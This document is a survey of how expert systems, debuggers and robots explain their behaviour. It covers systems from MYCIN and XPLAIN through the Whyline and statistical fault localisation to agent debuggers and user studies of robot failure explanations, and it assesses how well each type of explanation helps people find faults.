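TEIRESIAS prompted the expert to record why each new rule was needed. Davis explains that specialists on the project had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make little sense. According to the note for Rule 383, MYCIN had failed to infer the organism's category, which let Rule 184 go wrong. A later reader can learn from the note what the rule repaired, but not why an organism that enters through the gut is likely to belong to this family.

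William Clancey found the same gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without containing this reason, so typing WHY could not retrieve it. MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

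*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) argues that explanations produced from a program's code and traces generally have this gap. William Swartout worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is toxic at doses not much larger than the useful ones. The program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to the drug. If a physician asked how it dealt with calcium, it reported that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 when the level in the blood was above 10, but it could not explain why calcium mattered.

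The reason is that high calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and digitalis does the same. The programmer used this knowledge to write the code but didn't need to include it. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He calls an explanation that supplies the missing reason a justification, a term Sheh and Monteath use differently.

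Users did ask for such reasons. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

Clancey also notes that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken. In those cases, better record-keeping while writing the program would not have helped much, because the physicians had no reason ready to record.

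### Writing the program and recording the reasons

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the digitalis adviser and record how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes the system, which starts with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes, such as that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles are general methods for using those facts. One principle is to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that causes the same danger as more of the drug would.

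An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity". It finds the principle for that goal and searches the domain model for findings that fit it, such as low potassium and high calcium. The Writer then fills in the method for each finding, producing steps such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis". These steps create further goals, such as determining whether potassium is low, and the Writer keeps breaking goals down until only basic operations like multiplication remain.

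The record of this process is a tree that connects each line of the finished program to the goals, principles and facts that produced it. When a physician asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN translates the relevant part of the tree into English. It explains that the program uses the level to anticipate toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low.

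In some systems, programmers typed such sentences in by hand, but they could later change the code and forget to update the text. XPLAIN takes its justifications from the knowledge that the Writer used to produce the code, so they accurately reflect how the program was written.

XPLAIN's justifications don't reveal every fault. The program can also trace how it calculated a particular patient's dose. In one example, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a digitalis dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. Suppose a developer had entered the threshold as 1.1. The program would then reduce the dose even for patients with normal calcium. The trace would show the 1.1, and a physician would spot it at once. The justification would be unchanged, because high calcium does make digitalis more dangerous. The causal links in the domain model contain no numbers,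 so they provide no basis for choosing 11 over 1.1.

### Southwick's three categories

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, distinguishes three types of explanation in expert systems. A *reasoning trace*, such as MYCIN's, lists the steps that led to a conclusion. A *strategic* explanation describes the plan behind those steps. A *deep* explanation justifies a conclusion by linking it to a model of causes, and Southwick puts XPLAIN in this category.

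His example is a program that blames a clogged fuel filter for a car's engine failure. The trace is that the user reported a spluttering engine, and spluttering suggests a clogged filter. The strategic explanation is that the program checked the fuel system before the other engine systems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. The deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

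Suppose the filter is actually clean. A mechanic can use the trace to see which symptom and which rule to check. The strategic explanation might show that the program stopped before it got to the electrical system. The deep explanation doesn't help with this car, because it is true of clogged filters whether or not this car has one.

The trace was also the easiest to provide, since it needed no knowledge beyond the rules. Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had adopted it. Tong's system explained how a machine-translation program had arrived at its output. The grammar's writer could use the explanation for debugging, and a translator could use it to understand and edit the output.

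Southwick lists debugging as one of several needs, alongside assuring, persuading and training users. He warns that an explanation may leave people satisfied with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it. He would judge an explanation by whether users can act on the conclusion or refute it, which is a harder test than whether they believe it.

### Twenty auditors

The best-known experiment on these types of explanation measured users' belief in the system's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered trace, justification and strategy explanations, which are close to Southwick's categories, with justification in place of "deep". Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors,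 and justification was the most effective type for changing their attitudes.

This result makes sense for product design, because an auditor has to defend a decision to a client, and listing the rules applied is a poor defense. It also fits the MYCIN group's survey of 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable advice system.

But the experiment measured how far the auditors' beliefs moved towards the system's conclusions, not which explanation would help someone find a fault. If a justification persuaded an auditor to accept the result of a bad rule, that would count as a success on this measure. To test fault finding, researchers would have to plant bad rules, give each group a different type of explanation, and count how many people located the rules. The ranking is also based on only 20 auditors, so it is less certain than its frequent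 appearance in later work might suggest.

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, the stakes are high and answers are hard to check. People in those fields are most likely to miss a wrong answer when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

Some researchers separated the explanation from the reasoning. Michael Wick and William Thompson's REX, described in 1992, used its own body of knowledge to build an argument from the data to the expert system's conclusion. They called this *reconstructive* explanation. It took some information from the system's actual reasoning but could reorganise it substantially and add supporting material. They justified this by arguing that ordinary traces suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it.

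REX is designed to give post-hoc explanations. This may suit users, who often want the sort of tidy case a specialist would give afterwards, but it makes REX a poor guide to faults. If the expert system reached its conclusion through a bad rule, and REX can find a plausible argument for the same conclusion, the reader sees only the plausible argument.

### Can a justification expose a fault?

XPLAIN itself provides the best evidence against the simple division of labour suggested so far, in which traces are for engineers and justifications are for customers.

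The original digitalis adviser assumed that myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, made patients more sensitive to the drug. Swartout used the trace from this part of the program to show how unhelpful traces can be. Most of it is bookkeeping, with only a brief mention that the program set the reduction factor for myxedema to 0.67.

When he and his colleagues were writing the domain model for XPLAIN, they found that myxedema didn't fit the principle for anticipating toxicity. The principle required that a finding and the drug add to each other's effects, and myxedema did not combine with the other sensitivities in this way. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but doesn't make patients more sensitive to it. The program should have accounted for myxedema when calculating how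 fast the body gets rid of the drug.

The old trace had shown the faulty step accurately, but a reader could not tell that it was faulty, because the program was doing what its developers intended and their medical understanding was wrong. Finding this fault required the knowledge behind the rule, so the objection to the simple division of labour is a good one.

The researchers found the mistake while building XPLAIN, not by reading one of its justifications, because they had to state their reasons precisely enough for a computer to use. Swartout also notes that XPLAIN could not explain constraints like the one that exposed the mistake. He had left them out of the explanations because they seemed to be more about computing than medicine.

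*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a system that uses such reasons for repair. When a user reports a wrong or missing inference, the system tries to explain the failure, questioning the user if necessary, and then corrects or extends its knowledge.

A justification depends on the accuracy of the knowledge it draws on. If XPLAIN's domain model had contained a false statement about myxedema, the Writer could have produced a faulty program and a fluent justification for it. A cardiologist might have caught the false statement, because it would have been written out in the model, but a patient or a programmer probably would not. People can also find wrong reasons satisfying. Clancey mentions that medical students remember why bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid by thinking of bacteria eating it. Biologists have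 discredited this explanation, but it still leads students to the correct diagnosis.

A justification is most useful for finding faults when the engineer can compare it with what the program did. Suppose somebody had typed 80 instead of 8 as the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule, and the program refused the drug to a man of 70. A trace would lead the engineer to the rule, but if she had no medical training, she might see nothing odd about an age limit of 80. The justification alone, that tetracycline damages developing teeth, would sound like a good reason to be careful with the drug. With both, she would see that the age limit was wrong, because a 70-year-old's teeth are no longer developing.

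## Debuggers that answer why a program did something

MYCIN could answer WHY because it worked from rules that it could also print in English. Most programs contain no such rules. When a program produces a wrong result, the programmer guesses which code caused it and then checks the guess, often by setting a *breakpoint*, a marked line where the program pauses so that she can look at its variables. Ko and Myers (2010) report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* that in their earlier studies, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time.

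Their alternative, the Whyline, starts from the program's output. The programmer points at something wrong on the screen and picks a question about it from a menu, such as why a line is black or why a window did not open. Ko and Myers built the first version for Alice, a simple language for making animations, and described it in *Designing the Whyline* (2004). In a lab study, this version cut debugging time by a factor of eight. A later version works on ordinary Java programs.

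### Following a wrong price back to its source

Suppose a courier charges 3 euros per kilometre, plus 5 euros for any parcel over 20 kilograms. The program that works out the price has a fault on line 4, where the programmer typed 2 instead of 20:

```
1  name = read_name()
2  weight = read_scale()
3  distance = read_distance()
4  limit = 2
5  price = 3 * distance
6  if weight > limit:
7      price = price + 5
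8      print("Heavy parcel")
9  print(name, price)
```

An 8-kilogram parcel going 4 kilometres should cost 12 euros. The program prints "Heavy parcel" and a price of 17.

The Whyline first records the run. As the computer loads each part of a Java program, the Whyline inserts instrumentation that logs 55 kinds of event, including assignments, calls and branches, often with the values involved. It skips values it can work out from earlier entries. It also saves code the program refers to but never runs, which it may need to answer questions about things that did not happen. Once the program has stopped, the programmer moves a slider to the moment that interests her, clicks on the 17 and asks why it has that value.

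The Whyline answers by working backwards through the log. Some of the links it follows are *data dependencies*, which connect a value to the operation that produced it. Others are *control dependencies*, which connect an operation to the branch or call that caused it to run. For the 17, the links are:

1. Line 9 printed a value that came from line 7, which had added 5 to 12.
2. The 12 came from line 5, which had multiplied 3 by the distance from line 3.
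3. Line 7 ran because the test on line 6 was true: 8 is greater than 2.
4. The 8 came from the scale on line 2, and the 2 came from line 4.

These lines form a *dynamic slice*, the set of operations that affected one value in one run. Lines 1 and 8 are not in it because the customer's name and the "Heavy parcel" message didn't affect the price. Ruling out two of nine lines doesn't help much, and slices of real programs can also be too big to be useful. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) notes that programmers rarely use slicing tools.

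The Whyline makes slices easier to use by showing a few events at a time and offering each link as a follow-up question. The programmer can get from the 17 to the fault by asking only where the value came from, why line 7 ran and where the 2 came from. If a value passes unchanged through a dozen calls, the Whyline skips to its origin. This saves time unless the fault is in one of the skipped calls, so she can also go through them one by one.

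### Asking why something did not happen

Now suppose the programmer typed 200 on line 4. A 30-kilogram parcel going 4 kilometres should cost 17 euros, but the program prints 12. If she asks why, the links lead from line 9 to line 5 and then to line 3, and all three lines are correct. The dynamic slice leaves out the faulty line 4 because line 7 never ran, so nothing in the log connects the test on line 6 to the printed price. A *static* slice, the older kind that Mark Weiser proposed in the early 1980s, contains every line that could affect the price in any run, so it would include line 4 but is usually much larger.

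The programmer has to ask about what is missing, such as why "Heavy parcel" did not appear. The Whyline finds the instruction that would have printed it, on line 8, and checks whether it ran, since developers often misread a program's output. If it did not run, the Whyline looks for what prevented it. Perhaps nothing called the surrounding code, an error stopped that code early, or a branch went the other way. Here the test on line 6 was false because 30 is not greater than 200, which came from line 4. If line 6 had not run either, the Whyline would have looked for what prevented that too.

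The Whyline accepts "why didn't" questions about a particular value only when a variable has a few possible values, such as true and false. For a number, such as a price, a programmer can ask why the variable did not change, but not why it was not 17.

These answers are also less certain than answers about things that did happen. The Whyline needs a complete map of what could have called a piece of code to report that nothing called it. Java programs can make calls in ways the map does not show, so the Whyline may wrongly report that the code has no callers.

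### Did programmers find faults faster?

Nine people used the Whyline to look for a fault in a 500-line painting program whose colour sliders produced the wrong colours. The fault was a real mistake by the program's author, who had used the green slider's value for the blue part of the colour. The nine took a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for 18 self-described expert Java developers who had looked for the same fault with ordinary tools in an earlier study.

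Most of the Whyline users described themselves as novices, and the novices tended to do better than the skilled developers. According to Ko and Myers, the novices wondered aloud why the line was black and then asked that question. The skilled developers first guessed at a cause, such as the program ignoring a slider, and then looked for a question that would test their guess.

Ko and Myers (2009) describe a more careful experiment in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. They gave 20 master's students two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for drawing software designs. Half used the Whyline, and half used a breakpoint debugger with the same interface. The students had 30 minutes per report to find the cause and recommend a change.

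| | Whyline | Breakpoint debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the first report | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Solved the second report | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median text searches, first report | 0.5 | 7 |
| Median text searches, second report | 1 | 8 |

On the first report, the Whyline users were also about twice as fast. But that report was a request to remove a checkbox that did nothing, so the students only had to find the code that created it. Clicking on the checkbox and asking where it came from is an ideal way to do that, so the result provides little evidence of how well the Whyline helps people trace a wrong value to its cause.

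The second report is a better test. A drop-down list should have shown every class (a unit of Java code) in a project, but when two classes in different packages had the same name, it showed only one. The faulty code collected the names, without their packages, in a set that discarded duplicates. Four successes against none is encouraging, but the groups were small. If the tool made no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be about 9% by an exact test.

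The students almost never asked "why didn't" questions, even though the second failure was a missing name. They usually started from the name that did appear and worked back to the code that built the list. Waits of up to about a minute frustrated some who tried one.

Ko and Myers conclude that the Whyline is good at "finding the buggy method" but not at explaining what is wrong with it. The Whyline has no information about what the program should do. In the courier's program, it can show that the 2 came from line 4, but only someone who knows the tariff can tell that the value should be 20.

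Recording makes interactive programs run 2 to 8 times slower, and programs such as compilers 10 to 20 times slower. Runs of more than a few minutes produce too much data to analyse in a reasonable time. Like other heavy instrumentation, recording can also hide failures that depend on exact timing.

### Ranking lines by their presence in failing tests

*Statistical fault localisation* doesn't need a question from the programmer. It needs a collection of tests, some of which fail. The reasoning, which *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* sets out, is that code that runs mostly in failing tests is more likely to be faulty than code that runs mostly in passing ones. Tarantula, a widely studied technique by James Jones and colleagues, gives each line a score from 0 to 1:

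$$\text{score} = \frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}$$

Here *F* is the number of failing tests and *f* is how many of them ran the line. *P* and *p* are the same counts for passing tests.

With the 2 on line 4, the courier's program fails tests with parcels of 8 and 15 kilograms because it wrongly adds the surcharge. It passes tests with parcels of 1, 2 and 30 kilograms. Line 7 runs in both failing tests and one of the three passing tests (the 30-kilogram parcel), so it scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. Line 8 gets the same score. Line 4 runs in every test, so it scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, and ties with six other lines.

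The two highest-scoring lines are correct. They are close to the fault, so a programmer who started there might soon check the condition on line 6 and then the limit. But the scores show only which lines tend to run when the program fails. If line 4 had 200 and no parcel were that heavy, the tests would never run lines 7 and 8, and every other line would score 0.5.

Parnin and Orso tested whether such rankings help people. They asked 24 graduate students to find and fix one fault in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines and another in NanoXML, a 4,400-line library for reading XML files. Each student had Tarantula's ranked list for one task and only ordinary tools for the other. On Tetris, the average time was 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, it was 20 minutes 16 seconds with the list and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it. Neither difference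 was statistically significant.

The ten students who completed both tasks finished Tetris significantly faster with the list, averaging 8:51 instead of 14:28. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected these students based on their success in the experiment itself.

Parnin and Orso had ten more students use the lists for both tasks, but for one group they moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, though with so few students they could have detected only a large effect. Four students with the altered lists got around the lower Tetris ranking by starting from a line in third place, which was in the same function as the fault.

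Even when students reached the faulty line, they often did not recognise it. According to the logs, ten students clicked on it, but only one of them stopped using the list then. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. In a questionnaire, students asked for much of what the Whyline provides. Many wanted an explanation of why each line was on the list and a way to trace it back through its slice, and several wanted to see the values of variables.

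The ranking did have one advantage. The Tetris fault was a wrong number of possible orientations for the square block, which made the block rise when a player rotated it. Several students with ordinary tools left that number alone and changed the rotation code so that the block stayed in place, which removed the failure but not the fault. None of the students who used the ranking to fix the fault proposed this. Later, *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) addressed the criticism of plain rankings with an interactive technique that also uses the developer's feedback.

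### Programs made of beliefs, goals and plans

Whyline answers consist of assignments, calls and branches, which can differ greatly from what a programmer wants to know about a robot. Some programmers write a robot's decision-making code in a language built around *beliefs*, *goals* and *plans*. A belief here is a stored statement, such as "the lift is free". A goal is a stored statement of what the program should bring about. A plan is a list of steps, with a condition for when it applies.

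Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, argued that programmers of such agents could use these concepts to find faults. To find the cause of a defect, a programmer has to explain why the program behaved unexpectedly, and an agent's actions follow from its beliefs and goals. Hindriks described the "why" questions and their answers informally. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, defined them exactly for the AgentSpeak language.

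Winikoff explains an action by identifying an earlier point where the program could have gone another way and avoided the action. There may be many such points, so the debugger gives the closest ones and the programmer can ask "why?" again. The questions end at the goal the programmer initially gave the agent.

For example, suppose a robot has two plans for getting upstairs and uses the first one that applies:

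- Plan A: if the lift is free, take the lift.
- Plan B: if the ramp is clear, close the lid and drive up the ramp.

The robot drives up the ramp while the lift stands empty. For a step *S* in a plan, Winikoff's answer to "why did you do *S*?" has this form:

$$\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_i \neg G_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_j \text{success}(S_j)$$

*G* is the condition of the chosen plan, the *G<sub>i</sub>* are the conditions of the plans before it, and the *S<sub>j</sub>* are the steps before *S*. In words, the robot drove up the ramp because it had the goal of getting upstairs, believed the ramp was clear, did not believe the lift was free, and had closed its lid. If plan A had applied but failed, the answer would include that failure instead of the missing belief about the lift.

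An engineer who has seen the empty lift will ask why the robot did not believe that the lift was free. If the sensor code stores "lift available" but plan A checks for "lift free", the robot never has the belief that plan A needs, and this mismatch is the fault. The useful part of the answer was the explanation of why the robot did not use plan A.

### Rebuilding any past state

To answer why an agent did something, a debugger needs a record of what the agent believed at each moment. Running the program again may not help, because several agents acting at once rarely repeat the same run. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, therefore designed a trace that lets a programmer go back to any earlier state.

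The trace contains every change to an agent's incoming events, beliefs and goals. If an entry shows that the robot replaced the belief "at the door" with "in the hall", the debugger can step back by removing "in the hall" and restoring "at the door". The trace has to record the actual change and not just the instruction, because an instruction to add a belief that the agent already has changes nothing, and undoing it would wrongly delete the belief.

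Koeman and colleagues measured the overhead with four agents playing the video game Unreal Tournament 3. The table gives averages over ten one-minute runs. In each decision cycle, an agent takes in new information and chooses what to do.

| What the trace contains | Decision cycles | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
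| The same, plus locations in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording only the incoming events adds almost no overhead, but the programmer then has to rerun the agent to recover a state, and the rerun may differ if the agent makes random choices. Recording the changes as well lets the debugger go from one end of a one-minute run to the other in about half a second. The source locations let the programmer step through the code in either direction. The total overhead of about 10% is far below the Whyline's, mainly because an agent changes its beliefs much less often than a Java program changes its variables.

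Koeman and colleagues also checked whether tracing changed the failures, using programs that first-year students had written for simulated robots that collect blocks. In 42 systems of three agents each, it took an average of 11 runs to reproduce all the failures the researchers had found, and in a few cases around 300. Tracing did not significantly change these numbers. The results support both the need for a trace and the claim that this one does little to disturb the program.

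In one of Koeman and colleagues' examples, a test required a robot to pick up a block if it had the goal of holding the block and believed it was next to the block. The robot never picked it up. The programmer filtered the trace for the moments when both conditions held, went back to one and stepped through the code from there. Some of the decision rules were in the wrong order, so the program never reached the rule for picking up the block. This shows how the debugger can locate a fault, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

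### A button for the people who use the robot

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) adapts this kind of trace for people who are not programmers. The prototype works with the agent language Gwendolen. It also logs how the agent creates and chooses among plans, and it numbers the tasks the agent is working on, because the agent may switch between them. A dictionary supplied for each application translates the stored statements into English.

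If a user asks why a robot lifted some rubble, the explanation is that it had selected a plan that included lifting, because of its beliefs and the goal or event it was responding to. The user can click on a belief to see where it came from. By default, the explanation stops at the reasons for choosing the plan and omits earlier steps that succeeded, because the designers thought users would not generally count those steps as reasons.

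It also omits the plans that did not apply. For the robot on the ramp, the explanation would be that it had the goal of getting upstairs and believed that the ramp was clear. Both statements are true, but neither would lead an engineer to the missing belief about the lift. The prototype cannot answer "why not" questions either, so she would have to notice in the full trace that the robot had considered only one plan.

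The evaluation so far is informal. The researchers showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs, and the developers said the explanations would be useful to the aircraft's operators. Neither the operators nor anyone looking for a fault took part.

Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, present a method that takes account of what the person expected. The agent and the person take turns revealing parts of what each thinks happened until they find a difference or establish that they agree. In the ramp example, an engineer who expected the robot to believe that the lift was free would find the difference in that belief.

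### Checking decisions against requirements

None of these tools has a description of what the agent ought to do. *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025) adds one through a design pattern called TriQPAN. The pattern makes an agent log four things for each decision: what triggered it, the beliefs and other mental state the agent consulted, the process and criteria it applied, and the actions it took. The logged criteria point to a written requirement that developers and experts in the field agreed on beforehand.

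In one example, an agent has to get coffee for a researcher and goes to the kitchen. Asked why, it replies that it believed a staff card was available, that it had no money and that Ann was not in her office. It then cites the requirement that the kitchen plan applies if the agent believes a staff card is available. A separate module monitors the log and reports decisions that break a requirement. In a test, the system detected a range of deliberately planted errors.

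A monitor of this kind can detect some faults before anyone notices a failure. If the log recorded that the agent believed it had a card but did not treat the kitchen plan as applicable, the fault would have to be in the code that checks which plans apply, or in the requirement.

However, these requirements start from what the agent believes. The robot on the ramp never believed the lift was free, so it could satisfy a similar requirement that the lift plan applies whenever it holds that belief, and the monitor would report nothing wrong. The log entry would still help an engineer who had seen the empty lift, because it lists the beliefs used in the decision, including the false ones.

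## Robots that explain their failures to users

Debuggers are made for people who can read a program, but someone whose household robot has stopped usually can't, and mainly wants it to carry on. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied what such a person needs to know. They showed untrained people a robot failing at a household task, then asked them what was wrong and how to get it going again.

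### Six reasons for leaving the milk on the table

The robot was a simulated Fetch, a wheeled machine with one arm and a depth camera in its head. It had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The researchers simulated three types of failure, each with two possible causes:

| Type of failure | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Arm movement | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
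| Object detection | The object is missing, or something is hiding it |
| Navigation | The robot has lost track of its position, or its motor controller has malfunctioned |

The study calls a cause external if people can see it in the scene, as with a box in front of the milk. Internal causes, which often lie in hardware or software, leave no visible sign. In an earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) classed the two navigation failures as component faults and the other four as effects of the surroundings.

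One group of participants got no explanation. Four other groups read sentences that the researchers had written. All of these named the action that failed. Some added the context, some added the last action that had succeeded (the "history"), and some added both. For a hidden object, the sentences ran roughly like this:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Action | The robot could not find the object. |
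| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning this spot but could not find the object. |
| Action, context and history | The robot finished scanning this spot but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

Each participant first watched three successful runs, then six failures with no explanation as a baseline. They then watched twelve more failures, with whatever explanation their group received. After each failure, participants identified the cause and suggested a solution. The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 10 who had made no mistakes in the baseline and so probably weren't novices, which left 13 to 15 people in each group.

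### What context and history added

The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved on the baseline. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a person misses a cause or names one that is absent.

People whose explanations included context, with or without the history, improved more at naming the cause than people who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or an explanation without context (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing a solution than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007).

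The researchers recommend combining context with history, but their evidence for history is much weaker than their evidence for context. People who received history did better than those who received no explanation, both at naming causes (p = 0.003) and at choosing solutions (p = 0.006). That comparison can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of having any explanation.

The full explanation was particularly useful for internal failures, where it improved both the diagnosis and the choice of solution compared with no explanation. For external failures, no type of explanation significantly improved the choice of solution, perhaps because people could already see what to do.

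Naming the cause correctly is weak evidence that a participant can diagnose the robot's failure, because explanations that include context already state the cause. A participant who reads "hidden from view" can answer that something hid the object just by understanding the sentence. Choosing a solution is a better test. In the 2020 version, which had 45 participants, Das and colleagues found that explanations with context significantly improved this choice compared with explanations that named only the action. That makes sense, since someone told only that the arm could not reach the milk can't tell whether to push the carton closer or clear away the things around it.

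### From the robot's state to a sentence

A robot in somebody's home would have to produce these sentences itself. The researchers trained a neural network, of a kind originally developed for translation, to turn the robot's state into an explanation word by word. Its inputs include:

- the names of the objects where the robot is working, and whether the one it wants is among them
- the robot's distance from its destination and from the object
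- the distance between the object and its neighbours
- the robot's speed
- the status of each action, coded as 0 for active, 1 for completed and −1 for failed.

The researchers labelled every moment of 60 kitchen simulations with a suitable sentence, trained the network on them, and tested it on 12 office simulations with different objects. Ten trained versions of the network produced exactly the right sentence for an average of 82% of the failures. The network often confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", and it sometimes reported a motor controller error as an object out of reach. An owner who believed that report would move the milk instead of getting the motors fixed.

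In a second study, with 41 people, participants given the generated sentences were better at naming causes than those given no explanation (p = 0.0005). For solutions, the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Generated and handwritten sentences did not differ significantly, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had also chosen the best of the ten versions by how well it performed on the same office simulations that participants then watched.

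These sentences are post-hoc in Raymond Sheh's classification of robot explanations, because a separate network produces them by matching the robot's state to examples. The network can describe only six causes. If the robot failed for any other reason, the network would probably still produce one of its six explanations.

### Justifying a plan and explaining an error

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* distinguishes plan explanations from error explanations. A plan explanation justifies choosing one plan over another by showing that the chosen plan has a required property, such as the lowest cost. An error explanation gives the reason the robot stopped partway through a plan, for example why it is standing at the table without having picked up a drink. The distinction is useful because even a good justification of the plan would not help the person waiting for the drink.

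However, the researchers define error explanations on the assumption that the planning algorithm and the plan are both sound. Suppose a different robot has an arm that reaches 60 centimetres, but somebody has set the robot to park 70 centimetres from tables. Every morning it reports that the cup is out of reach, and its owner pushes the cup closer and gets her coffee. The explanation is true and the recovery always works, but the fault is the parking distance. To find that fault, an engineer would have to ask why the cup was out of reach, which this type of explanation does not address.

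Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, point out that justifying a plan doesn't show that the algorithm behind it suits the environment. They propose a third type of explanation, which reports whether the algorithm's assumptions currently hold and how likely the robot is to succeed. In one simulated trial, a robot arranging blocks on a table reported that its chance of success was about 0.05, but would have been 0.75 if an assumption called "setup grippable" had held.

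This could help an engineer find a mismatch between the algorithm and the table that an ordinary error explanation might miss. But the 0.75 is a prediction from a statistical model trained on 47 trials. Nobody changed the blocks and ran the trial again, so the suggested cause is untested.

### Reporting a failure before it happens

A robot that checks its assumptions can also report a problem before it fails. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late reports using videos of a real Fetch robot putting screws into gearbox kits. The robot followed a behaviour tree, a branching structure that determines which action to try next and what to do if one fails.

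In the reactive version, the robot tried an action and then reported what had failed, for example that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it. For the proactive version, the researchers added checks to the tree by hand. When a check failed, the robot named the violated assumption and said it would be unable to complete that part of the task. In a baseline version, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task.

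Each of 186 people watched three videos, covering all three versions and all three failures. They then picked the cause of each failure from a list. The table gives the share who picked the true cause:

| Failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin during the search | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray for the screws was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

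Participants also rated the proactive robot as more trustworthy (4.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the reactive one), and 127 of them preferred its explanations. The two robots' reports differed in content as well as timing. The proactive reports gave a reason for the failure, while the reactive ones only named the action that failed. A later report that gave the same reason might have done just as well.

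When the bin was empty, the reactive report was true but misleading. The robot had detected no screws because there were none, but 52% of the people who heard the report concluded that it had failed to detect screws that were in the bin. An engineer who made the same inference would start by checking the camera. After reactive reports, people's average confidence in their answers was 5.7 out of 7, although most of them picked the wrong cause in two of the three failures.

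A handwritten check can catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. Farooq (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which take both images and text, could give early warnings. Adding data on the robot's own movement helped only some models, and the best set-up depended on whether accurate assessment or timely warning mattered more.

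### What motion-planning experts want explained

A motion planner works out how a robot should move its body and joints to reach a goal without hitting anything. It typically returns either a path or a failure message that gives no reason. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 people with at least a year's experience with such planners.

The experts surveyed mostly blamed the method when asked for typical reasons for failures and odd movements, citing too little computing time, a poor initial guess or a badly chosen parameter. When asked what explanations a planner could usefully provide, many cited the problem itself, such as an object that was too far away or a cluttered environment. An engineer would look for a fault among the reasons about the method, but a person in the kitchen could act only on those about the object and the clutter.

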